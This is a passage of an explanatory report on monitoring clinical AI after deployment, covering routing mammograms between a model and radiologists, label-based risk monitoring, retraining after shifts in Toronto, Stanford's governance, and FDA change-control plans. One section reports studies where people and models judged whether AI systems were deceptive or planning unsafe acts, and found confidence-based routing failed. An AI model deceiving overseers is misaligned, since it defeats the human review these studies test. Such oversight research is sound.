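The model decided 38% of exams alone, which reduced radiologists' reading by the same share. Recalls were 23.6 per 1,000 exams instead of 23.9, and cancers detected were 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7, a difference of roughly two cancers in about 20,700 test exams. The certainty measure identified easier exams, since the model's AUROC was 0.96 where it was certain and 0.87 where it was not.

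This is good evidence that routing can save work when nothing has changed. It can't show whether the thresholds would still work after a shift, because both halves came from the same region and the same years (2003 to 2018).

Suppose a software update alters the images, as in the British case in which recalls tripled. If the model becomes less certain and decides only 20% of exams, radiologists have to read 800 per 1,000 instead of 620. The extra work is inconvenient but safe, and they would notice it quickly. It is more dangerous if the model stays certain but makes more mistakes. For every 1,000 exams screened in the Dutch data, the ones the model decided alone contained about 3.7 cancers, and it caught 85% of them. If that fell to 60%, the programme would miss about one more cancer per 1,000 exams screened, and no radiologist would have looked at the exam.

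Confidence often falls when a shift is harmful. In the comparison of 16 monitoring signals described earlier, the model's plain confidence triggered an alarm for 95% of batches with a harmful shift. But those alarms came from averages over 128 cases, and a falling average doesn't mean the model is uncertain about the particular cases it gets wrong. In a pure concept shift, confidence doesn't change, so the software would route cases as it did before.

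Radiologists could read a random sample of the exams that the model decides alone, though this would use up some of the time the model saves. The hospital could also plot the share of exams the model sends to people. This would require no extra reading, but it would not reveal errors that the model makes without a change in its confidence.

Another approach is to route unfamiliar cases to people, however confident the model is. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes this, but notes that a model may still do better than a person on cases only slightly outside its training data. The hospital would therefore need some data from after deployment to decide how unfamiliar a case must be before it goes to a person. Pearson, Alves and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that no single routing rule is robust to shifts, and propose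 that the software switch between rules according to its uncertainty.

The routing rule can also update as cases arrive. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested a related method in which a person and a model together produce a short list of possible answers that should include the right one a set share of the time. In separate simulations, the data became noisier or the people changed how they made their choices. A fixed rule drifted away from the target share and did not recover, while a rule that kept updating stayed close to it. Changes in the people are easy to overlook, but a hospital with a stable model could still need new thresholds because experienced staff had left.

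### People and models on unfamiliar topics

Two studies from 2026 compared people alone, AI alone and a combination of the two on a wide range of questions. They also test case review for language models, since many of the questions were about whether an AI system was being deceptive or planning something unsafe. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and online participants without special expertise. On 952 test questions, the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time. The best rule for routing questions between them reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

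Human review could in principle have helped more, because the people were right and the model was wrong on about 9% of the questions, but the software couldn't identify those questions. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the larger study, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Here people and AI were about equally accurate, which gives routing a better chance of helping. Three people voting together were right on 62.5% of questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. A perfect router, which would choose a right answer whenever either had one, would have reached 78.0%.

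Real routing rules achieved almost none of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of human help. On average, the best rule for each combination was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Even this figure overstates how well the rules worked, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best rule. They fitted the rules on data from only six of the eight question sets, so part of the test involved unfamiliar tasks.

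Shi and colleagues also measured how AI help affected people's accuracy. On questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when they saw a list of up to three AI answers with reasons. A second method, in which Google's Gemini broke the question into parts, lowered accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions the models got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

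This is the danger in the example with 100 errors, where reviewers correct fewer errors once software helps them. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. People were also helped with suggested answers, which might mislead them more than a plain warning would. Rishub Jain led both 2026 projects, and they share several other researchers and methods, so their similar results are not fully independent.

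Byun and Wilder asked more directly whether a combination that works on some topics also works on a new one. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, combined forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models, using the formula:

θ̂ = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>H</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>AI</sub>

Here θ̂ is the combined forecast, φ<sub>H</sub> is the human forecast and φ<sub>AI</sub> is the model's. The researchers chose the weights β using all topics but one, then tested the formula on the remaining topic. They compared the result with that of a formula fitted to that topic.

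Some topics transferred well. For questions about prices, the average squared error was 0.178 with weights from other topics and 0.343 with weights from the same topic, perhaps because the other topics supplied more data. For experiments on the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, weights from other topics raised the error by 0.0072. That is a large increase, given that human forecasts, after a simple statistical adjustment, had an average error of 0.0052 across all the experiments in that dataset. The researchers found no consistent way to predict which topics would transfer badly.

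Their theory helps explain why combining is hard after a shift. It assumes that the person knows how their own forecasts relate to the truth and how often the AI agrees with them, but is unsure how accurate the AI is. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. In the simplest version of the theory, adding some positive multiple of the AI's forecast to the person's is guaranteed to help only if:

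γ < δ × Var(φ<sub>H</sub> | θ) / Var(φ<sub>H</sub>)

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is due to error. If δ is 0.4, γ has to be below 0.2 when half of the variation is error, and below 0.04 when only a tenth is. So the more accurate the person is, the less overlap in errors the guarantee allows.

The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 in one dataset and 0.22 in the other. Asking the AI to reason differently from people usually did not make the correlation negative. A person might still benefit from the AI in these conditions, but couldn't be sure without checking some outcomes.

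### Using human labels to correct an automated estimate

People can also help the monitor by checking a sample of the labels that a language model or other software produces. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the automated labels for most records and estimates their bias from the records that experts have also read:

R̂ = (η/N) Σ ℓ(f(x̃<sub>j</sub>), ỹ<sub>j</sub>) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>) − η ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), ỹ<sub>i</sub>)]

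R̂ is the estimated error rate of the deployed model f. The first sum covers the N records, x̃, that no expert has read, and the second covers the n records, x, that experts have read. The expert's label is y and the automated label is ỹ. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model's prediction disagrees with the label and 0 otherwise. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the automated labels, and setting it to 0 makes the estimate an ordinary audit.

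In a normal week, the invented hospital's model wrongly flags 60 of 1,000 patients and misses 10, for a total of 70 errors. Suppose a language model labels every record, experts read 100 chosen at random, and η is 1.

1. In the 900 records that no expert reads, the automated labels imply 81 errors, or 9%.
2. In the 100 that experts read, the automated labels imply 9 errors, but the experts find 7. The automated labels therefore overstate the error rate by 2 percentage points.
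3. The corrected estimate is 9% + 7% − 9%, or 7%.

An ordinary audit of the same 100 records would also give 7% here, but it would vary more from week to week, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. If the language model wrongly adds errors in 2% of records and otherwise agrees with the experts, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The best choice of η, about 0.7 here, reduces this to about 1.4 points. An ordinary audit would need more than 300 records to match that.

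The broken laboratory feed raises the error rate from 7% to 9%. If experts read 100 records a week, they would need about 11 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming a single test at the 5% level and a known normal error rate. Adding the automated labels would reduce that to three or four weeks.

The estimate is correct on average even if the language model is poor, because the experts' labels remove the model's bias. A poor model makes the estimate more variable, so the method lowers η when the automated labels are unreliable. It must choose η using only earlier data, because choosing it after seeing this week's results could bias the estimate. The experts must also read a random sample. The method treats their labels as correct, so if radiologists copy the AI's mistakes, the correction will contain the same mistakes.

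The method uses the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, and its limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the automated labels are.

The researchers tested this on two simulated shifts, using one true label and 15 automated labels at each step. In the first, they gradually added noise to small photographs. In the second, they gave a language model questions it couldn't answer correctly.

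| | Photographs | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate passes the tolerance | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with true labels only | About step 800 | About step 530 |
| Alarm with true and automated labels | About step 760 | About step 500 |

The delay fell from 200 steps to 160 for the photographs and from 250 to 220 for the language model. If each step were a day, the hospital would still get the alarm for the photographs more than five months late. A method that used only automated labels raised no alarm for the photographs during the test.

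These gains are smaller than in the hospital example, partly because the method monitors an average that includes all the good weeks before the shift. The alarm for the language model came sooner, at about step 450, when GPT-4.1 supplied better automated labels. But the limit on false alarms was 25%, which is higher than many hospitals would want, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

### Which studies tested a shift

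None of these studies followed a deployed model through a change that occurred naturally. Several introduced a change by making predictions harder or switching to new topics, and the others tested only the errors a model makes when nothing has changed.

| Method | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Warnings and endorsements | Mixed unusual cases with typical ones |
| Five submodels for brain bleeds | Nothing, apart from the share of scans with a bleed |
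| Hiding doubtful predictions | Nothing |
| Routing mammograms | Nothing |
| Routing questions between people and AI | Nothing in the first study; two new question sets in the second |
| Combining forecasts | Moved to a new topic |
| Updating the human-AI rule | Simulated noise and a change in people's choices |
| Correcting automated labels | Simulated noise and harder questions |

The two question-answering studies come closest to directly comparing people, software and the two together. But the software in them answered the questions itself, rather than monitoring another model that people were also checking. There seems to be no published comparison of a monitor alone, reviewers alone and both together on the same cases after a real shift.

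A hospital group could run such a study with old records from before and after a known change, such as the mammography update. It would randomly assign radiologists to read the exams with or without the monitor's warnings, and score the monitor alone on the same exams. It would need about 250 of the model's errors in each group to detect an increase in the share corrected from 30% to 42%, as in the earlier example. The real number would be higher, because this estimate assumes every decision is independent and each radiologist would read many exams.

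## Responding to an alarm

A control chart or a run of complaints can show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. Staff then have to check whether the alarm is real, find the cause, decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime, and choose a remedy. The order can vary. For example, a hospital that suspects serious harm may have to restrict the model before anyone knows the cause.

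### Confirming the alarm

Dolin and colleagues treat a change in the data and a fall in performance as needing separate tests. An alarm from a test on the inputs is evidence only of a change in the data, so the next step is to measure performance.

Repeating the input test on new records guards only against false alarms caused by chance. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise two of these in a row only 0.25% of the time, but a lasting, harmless change in the patients will keep setting off the test.

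The hypothetical hospital would learn more by reading records. If the laboratory feed has broken, 100 records of patients who had an urgent call but were not flagged should contain about twice as many missed patients as usual. Reading them would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Waiting another week for the control chart would mean ten more missed patients.

A temporary technical problem may also trigger the alarm. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes software that retries failed requests and logs every prompt and response, as well as errors in a structured form. Engineers can use these logs to distinguish a brief connection failure from a wrong data setting or a mistake by the model.

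### Finding the cause

The data feed is usually the quickest thing to check. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful test at Stanford, where language models carry out fixed tasks such as screening patients for a service. For each new task, the hospital keeps a set of past patient records with the correct answers. Staff periodically extract some of these records again and compare them with the originals.

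A past patient's history shouldn't have changed, so a difference between the copies suggests a fault in retrieving the data or a change in another hospital system. If the copies match but performance on current patients has fallen, the patients or their treatment may have changed. But the test can miss a fault that affects only new records. For example, it might not have revealed the Mayo Clinic's troponin problem if older results kept their old code.

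Sorting the errors by ward, machine and date helps narrow down the cause. If errors begin on every ward in the same hour, a software change is the likely cause. If they build up over months on one ward, its patients or treatments may have changed. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* recommends that data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts interpret such signals together and document what they decide. A data scientist may not know about a ward's new treatment, or a doctor about a replaced server.

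### Keeping, restricting or switching off the model

The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends pausing the model first, then recalibrating it and, if necessary, retiring it. Pausing first made sense for Michigan's sepsis alert, but it could do harm at the invented hospital, where the model still catches 30 of the 50 patients who deteriorate each week. If nurses caught only 20 in 50 in time before the model was introduced, switching it off could mean missing ten more patients a week. The relevant comparison is with care without the model, which hospitals can often estimate with the help of records from before its launch.

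If the fault affects only one ward or scanner, it is often better for the hospital to switch the model off there and keep it running elsewhere. Staff need to know where it is off, because they may take the absence of a flag as a sign that a patient is safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, recommends choosing between review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal according to the level of risk.

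### Matching the remedy to the cause

Recalibration changes the probabilities attached to a model's scores and usually leaves patients ranked in the same order. Retraining fits the model again to newer data, which can change the ranking but requires many more patients with known outcomes. Neither is a good response to an alarm caused by a broken data feed.

| What has changed | Suitable remedy | What would make matters worse |
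|---|---|---|
| Data error, such as missing laboratory results | Repair the feed and score the affected patients again | Retraining on the faulty records |
| Covariate shift, such as more patients over 80 | None if the model handles them well; otherwise retrain with more of them | Switching off a model that still works |
| Label shift, such as fewer patients deteriorating | Rescale the predicted risks | Forcing the scores back to their old distribution |
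| Concept shift, such as a new treatment | Recalibrate if everyone's risk falls in proportion; otherwise retrain on recent outcomes | Retraining mostly on outcomes from before the treatment |
| New scanner or imaging software | Convert the scores from that machine | Converting the scores from every machine in the same way |
| Staff successfully treat flagged patients | Leave the model alone | Retraining as if nobody had treated them |

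For a pure label shift, the correction is a short calculation. If the share of patients with the outcome changes from π to π′, then:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

In the invented hospital's quiet month, the share of patients who deteriorate falls from 5% to 2.5%, so the software multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.49. A risk of 40% becomes about 24%, which matches the precision of the flags that month.

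Retraining a model on faulty data can leave it inaccurate even after the data are fixed. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have an abnormal laboratory result and 30 of them deteriorate, compared with 20 of the 900 whose result is normal. The true risk for a patient with a normal result is 2.2%. The feed then loses 40% of the results, and the software fills the gaps with normal values. The records now show 940 patients with a normal result, of whom 32, or 3.4%, deteriorate. A model retrained on these records would learn the 3.4% figure. Once engineers repaired the feed, it would overestimate the risk of patients with normal results by about half.

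Retraining can also undo the model's success. If treatment prevented nine in ten of the expected cases, a model retrained on outcomes from that period would learn to rate flagged patients as fairly low risk and might stop flagging them, leaving up to 36 more patients a week to deteriorate. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* warns more generally that errors can grow when a tool learns unchecked from its own outputs.

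Before staff rely on a repaired model again, the hospital can run it silently, with its output hidden from them. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes Stanford's software for running models inside its records system, reports a silent trial in which twelve models performed differently from estimates based on past data. If the repaired model's sensitivity were 80%, a one-week silent trial at the invented hospital would measure it to within about 11 percentage points, and a four-week trial to within about 6.

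### Correcting scores after a change of equipment

Recalibration normally requires outcomes, which can take months to arrive in cancer screening. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need outcomes. The method assumes that a new scanner has changed the model's scores but not how well they rank patients.

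1. Save the model's scores for a set of images from the old scanner.
2. Collect its scores for recent images from the new one.
3. Replace each new score with the old score at the same percentile. If 10% of women scored above 0.6 on the old scanner and 10% score above 0.8 on the new one, 0.8 becomes 0.6.

The researchers set a breast-cancer model's threshold on scanner A so that sensitivity equalled specificity, then tested it on images from three other makes of scanner. The table shows Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance.

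| Scanner | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index more than doubled for scanner B and hardly changed for the other two scanners, where the correction mainly restored the intended balance between missed cancers and needless recalls. The correction worked well with only 250 cases from the new scanner, but the researchers suggest using 500, which many screening sites collect within days. They also simulated a software update that sharpened the images, and the correction adapted quickly using the previous two weeks of scans.

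Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops AI for breast screening. The changes over time were simulated. The scanner B images came from Hungary and the reference images from Britain, so the two sets may have differed in more than equipment.

Matching the scores to their old distribution can do harm if the share of patients with the disease has changed. If the invented hospital had a bad month in which 100 patients deteriorated each week, its model would flag about 137 patients. The method would cut the flags back to 100 just when more patients needed attention. It also can't help with the broken laboratory feed, because it never changes the order of the scores and so can't move the missed patients up the list.

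Roschewitz and colleagues say hospitals shouldn't use the correction automatically when they know too little about the cause of a shift. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that people can look for other explanations.

Other studies have paired monitoring with different remedies. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, lists a 2025 study in which monitoring that accounted for feedback could avoid harmful retraining. It also lists a 2026 study in which the responses included changing routing rules and replacing a model, and a large Canadian study of retraining.

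### Retraining after an alarm in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and transfusions, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its deployment on data from 2019 and 2020.

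To detect shifts without outcome data, one study applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the outputs of a model trained on the original data, a combination that had worked best on artificial shifts. It detected differences in age, in admissions from nursing homes and other hospitals, and between academic and community hospitals. At one hospital it also detected changes in how many patients had BNP tests (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer tests (used to look for clots). It found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test. It also found no overall shift from the pandemic, but a 14-day rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

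The detector can't separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, so the researchers used known outcomes to check which shifts did harm. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. The margins of error come from training the model five times, so they may understate the uncertainty in small groups of patients.

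One remedy was transfer learning, in which a model first learns from many hospitals and then trains further on data from the hospital that will use it. The effects depended on the type of hospital:

- Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average at both academic and community hospitals.
- Initial training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, though there were only two of them.
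- Further training on growing amounts of community data made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals.
- Further training on hospitals of the same type helped everywhere except one hospital, which did best when the researchers left out the data from one of the others.

The other remedy, retraining the model after an alarm, worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings included an update every 120 days, based on the latest 60 days of data, and a p-value threshold of 0.01. Longer training caused "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses what it learned from earlier data.

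Subasri and colleagues report that, during the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's (p = 0.007). That gain is hard to believe. The AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing, yet the study reports values of 0.75 to 0.87 for it across diagnostic groups. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a similar model covering seven hospitals hardly got worse during the pandemic. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint or use another unit. If it means 0.44 percentage points, the gain is negligible. Subasri and colleagues also seem to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months in which they measured the gain, which would inflate the result.

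Raising an alarm did not require knowing which patients had died, but retraining the model did. Two weeks into a new epidemic, about three-quarters of the latest 60 days of data would still come from before it began. Because a data shift alone was enough to trigger retraining, a broken laboratory feed could also have triggered it, and the model would then have been trained on the faulty records.

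### Who acts at Stanford Health Care

Someone has to be responsible for stopping such an update. The interviews in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that most institutions monitor their models only ad hoc. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model.

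Under the framework that Keyes and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, each system has a monitoring plan that lists what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person must do. The plans cover system integrity, performance and impact, meaning whether the system still benefits patients and clinicians.

One system monitored this way uses a language model to identify inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care, which aims to keep people comfortable near the end of life. Staff check system integrity by tracking errors, delays and the number of records processed. To assess performance, clinicians record whether they agree with the model, and Shah and colleagues report that 81% of this feedback was positive. To assess impact, the hospital tracks referrals, and 20% of the patients clinicians confirmed were later referred to inpatient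 hospice care.

The response depends on which measure shows a problem. In the talk *Trust but verify*, Keyes (2025) explains that if clinicians start to disagree with a model more often, the data science team looks for causes such as new habits in writing notes, and may change the model's instructions. A low referral rate when agreement is high suggests a cause other than the model's accuracy, such as a lack of places or the wishes of patients and families. Neither rate accounts for suitable patients whom the model never suggested.

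Monitoring can also lead a team to retire a model. Stanford runs automated reports that estimate how often its language models make statements that a patient's record doesn't support. The August 2025 report found a much higher rate for GPT-4o mini than for the other two models in use, and the team recommended replacing it.

Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles for health systems with limited resources. Much of the expense is clinicians' time. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, grading criteria written by clinicians cost about 1,000 times as much as those written by a language model. Stanford's chat tool for searching patient records costs about $1,500 a month in model fees. At $120 an hour, the physician rate Shah and colleagues assume, the invented hospital's audit of 800 records would cost about $16,000, or more than ten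 months of those fees.

Stanford reduces the extra work of human review by collecting clinicians' verdicts during their normal work. But it still needs some independent checks, because clinicians can come to agree with the model more often without the model improving.

### When a better model makes its users worse

An update that makes a model more accurate can still lead to worse decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that a model is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but that now makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the model for these patients and so is likely to miss its errors.

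In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. A model classified each object, and the player could accept its answer or have the right one computed. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. The model was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a simple pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong on every blue square.

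After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the model's accuracy to 85%. For some players the remaining errors fell within the old pattern, for example only on small blue squares, while for others the update introduced new errors. The table shows how this difference affects a player who has learned the old pattern perfectly and hasn't yet noticed the change. The last row is the worst case, in which all the errors are new.

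| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| After, with errors in the old pattern | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| After, with errors elsewhere | 65% | 15% | 0.2 cents |

In the experiment, players whose model became more accurate but made new errors did worse than players whose model never changed. Those whose model kept to the old pattern of errors did better. Performance settled again as players learned the new pattern, so much of the harm came during the transition. This could take longer in a hospital, where a doctor may not learn for weeks that a prediction was wrong. But a doctor can examine the patient, whereas players could not judge the objects in the game themselves.

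Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Researchers trained simple models to predict hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The AUROC of one type of model rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility was only 0.40, meaning the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Few real updates change the training data this much, so most would probably be more compatible. The researchers could improve compatibility by penalizing new errors during training. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, though a large one had a greater effect.

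*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends this by fitting the penalty to each user, since different people learn to trust a model on different cases. In one of its tests, the "users" were groups in a dataset, such as husbands, wives and unmarried people, so the result doesn't show how real people would respond. The best version improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 13% on average, with wide variation between groups.

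Frequent retraining, as in the Toronto study, could keep moving a model's errors before staff have learned where they are. Hospitals that use commercial language models face a similar problem, because the companies update and withdraw models on their own schedule. Stanford reruns its test cases whenever that happens. Comparing the results case by case would reveal more than comparing the totals. Suppose an old model gets 80 of 100 test cases right and its replacement gets 85, but 10 of those 85 are cases the old model got wrong. Then the new model fails 5 cases that the old one got right, and the hospital could show those cases to staff before switching models.

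## Meeting the rules for medical AI after approval

A company that sells an AI medical device in the United States generally has to apply to the FDA again before releasing a change that alters the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining the model on data from recent patients can easily count as such a change, so a company that knows how to fix its model may still have to wait for a review.

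Since 2022, US law has let companies seek permission in advance for changes to a device by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the company can later make the changes listed in the plan without another application. The FDA first finalised its advice on plans for AI in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued a new version (2025) the following August. The August version keeps the three-part plan and still has six worked examples. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) is a law firm's summary of that version.

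### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each change the company plans to make. The FDA wants these changes to be few, specific and testable. The company must also explain whether people or software will carry out each update, how often updates will happen, and whether every customer will get the same version or some hospitals will get their own.

The modification protocol explains how the company will collect new data, retrain the model, and test and release each update. The developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The company sets the pass mark in advance. If an update fails and the company can't resolve the cause, it must record the failure and not release the update.

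The tests compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original detects small losses that add up over several updates. If each version were compared only with the previous one and could lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could take a model from 80% to 70% without failing a test.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what happens if the company makes them all. For example, reducing false alarms and adding a new type of scanner might each be safe alone but cause missed cases together.

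The company keeps the test results for each update in its own records, and the FDA does not check them before the update is released. If the company later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has already made, but the FDA does not intend to review those updates again.

### Which changes qualify

A plan can cover better performance from retraining on the same kind of data, new sources of data such as another make of scanner, and sometimes a new input such as the patient's age. It can also cover improvements for a particular group of patients, provided that the device was already meant for them. The device has to keep its intended use. The FDA's invented examples show where it would draw the line:

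| Device | Change inside the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A new claim of better performance in some children |
| Feeding tube checker for chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |

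The company first assesses a change outside the plan under the ordinary rules. If the change is minor, the company may only have to document it. A significant change needs a new application, and a change to the plan itself usually does too.

A company can also list a change correctly and then be unable to follow its own protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a company plans to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but it needs a new application because it has to define the correct answers differently than its protocol specifies. This could easily happen after a real shift. If hospitals adopted a new definition of sepsis, a company that had promised to test its model against the old one might no longer be able to get the labels it needed.

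The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but a device whose maker departs from an authorised plan would generally be illegal to sell, and the agency could seize it or go to court.

### An example: fewer false alarms in intensive care

One of the FDA's examples resembles the model at the invented hospital. A device in an intensive care unit analyses heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker has an authorised plan to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original's.

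The FDA uses letters instead of numbers for these limits. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 points. The company then has to show that the new version's sensitivity is above 87%. If the new version detects 90 of 100 unstable patients, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 83%, and the update fails. If it detects 450 of 500, the interval stays just above 87%, and the update passes. The company then changes the label, tells its customers and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

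In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The company can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan included no method for testing such predictions.

The example also shows that updates can still be slow under a plan. A hospital where 50 patients a week become unstable would take ten weeks to supply the 500 test cases, and the company would need more cases for retraining. After a sudden shift, collecting the data could take as long as waiting for a regulator's review.

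### What the guidance requires on monitoring

A PCCP authorises changes to a model in advance, but it doesn't detect when the model needs them. The FDA mentions data drift as one possible trigger for retraining. Someone still has to test for that drift.

The December 2024 text is fairly weak on monitoring. The FDA "anticipates" that manufacturers will monitor safety and effectiveness as they release updates. It says they should describe their surveillance plans, which "may include real-world monitoring", but it defines "should" as a recommendation. An appendix suggests questions for companies to answer, including whether they have a risk-based plan to monitor performance in use "and, if not, why is it not necessary?" A company can therefore propose a plan without such monitoring if it justifies the omission.

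Other, more demanding questions in the appendix cover how the company will notice a decline in one group of patients, how it will respond to unexpected failures, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. Brown and Szewczyk write that, under the August 2025 version, update procedures should cover monitoring and the criteria for such a rollback, among other things.

FDA staff described these plans as fully optional in a webinar transcribed as *Final Guidance* (2025). A company with an authorised plan may never use it, and the FDA does not count that as a breach, so a plan to retrain after a shift doesn't oblige anyone to retrain. Rotalinti and colleagues, whose expert group the UK medicines regulator hosted, therefore overstate the American position when they write that these plans explicitly require manufacturers to monitor their models throughout deployment.

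The tests in the protocol don't replace monitoring either. Suppose a company retrains the invented hospital's model while the laboratory feed is broken, then tests it on new records from the same feed. Both datasets would contain the false normal results, so the model could pass. The FDA asks how a company will handle missing data, but the software would already have filled these gaps.

### How common surveillance plans are

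Yesil (2026) says in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and that regulators have lacked a central way to track how they perform in use.

The 9% figure for surveillance plans, from the review that Dolin and colleagues cite, is a poor guide to how many companies monitor their products. Companies can leave confidential commercial information out of the FDA's public summaries, so some may have plans that outsiders can't see. Others may publish plans they don't carry out. The figure does suggest that a hospital usually can't learn from public documents how a manufacturer would notice a decline.

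Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about radiology, which accounts for about 76% of the authorised devices. They write in their 2026 policy brief that most deployed systems lack robust monitoring. They developed the monitor made of five submodels, so they have a method to promote, but their claim fits the interviews in which hospital staff described monitoring as mostly ad hoc.

A hospital can find out whether a device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA recommends that the label mention the plan and that the public summary describe the planned changes and how users will learn of them. It is worth checking for a plan before buying a device, because an update can shift a model's errors to the kinds of cases where staff have learned to trust it.

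### What adverse-event reports can show

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and publishes them in its MAUDE database. These reports work best for sudden, obvious failures, such as a pump that stops. A gradual decline in a predictive model's performance rarely produces an event that anyone would attribute to the model, because staff expect it to miss some patients.

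Suppose 50 hospitals use the invented model, it misses 10 patients a week at each hospital, and staff report one in every 500 missed patients. The FDA would receive about 52 reports a year.

| What goes wrong | Missed patients a week, all hospitals | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 52 |
| The laboratory feed breaks at one hospital | 510 | 53 |
| A faulty update doubles the misses everywhere | 1,000 | 104 |

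With the faulty update, about two reports would arrive each week instead of one, and an analyst would probably notice within two or three months. The broken feed at one hospital would add only one report a year, which nobody could distinguish from chance. National reports are therefore better suited to detecting faults in the product than faults in one hospital's data or changes in its patients.

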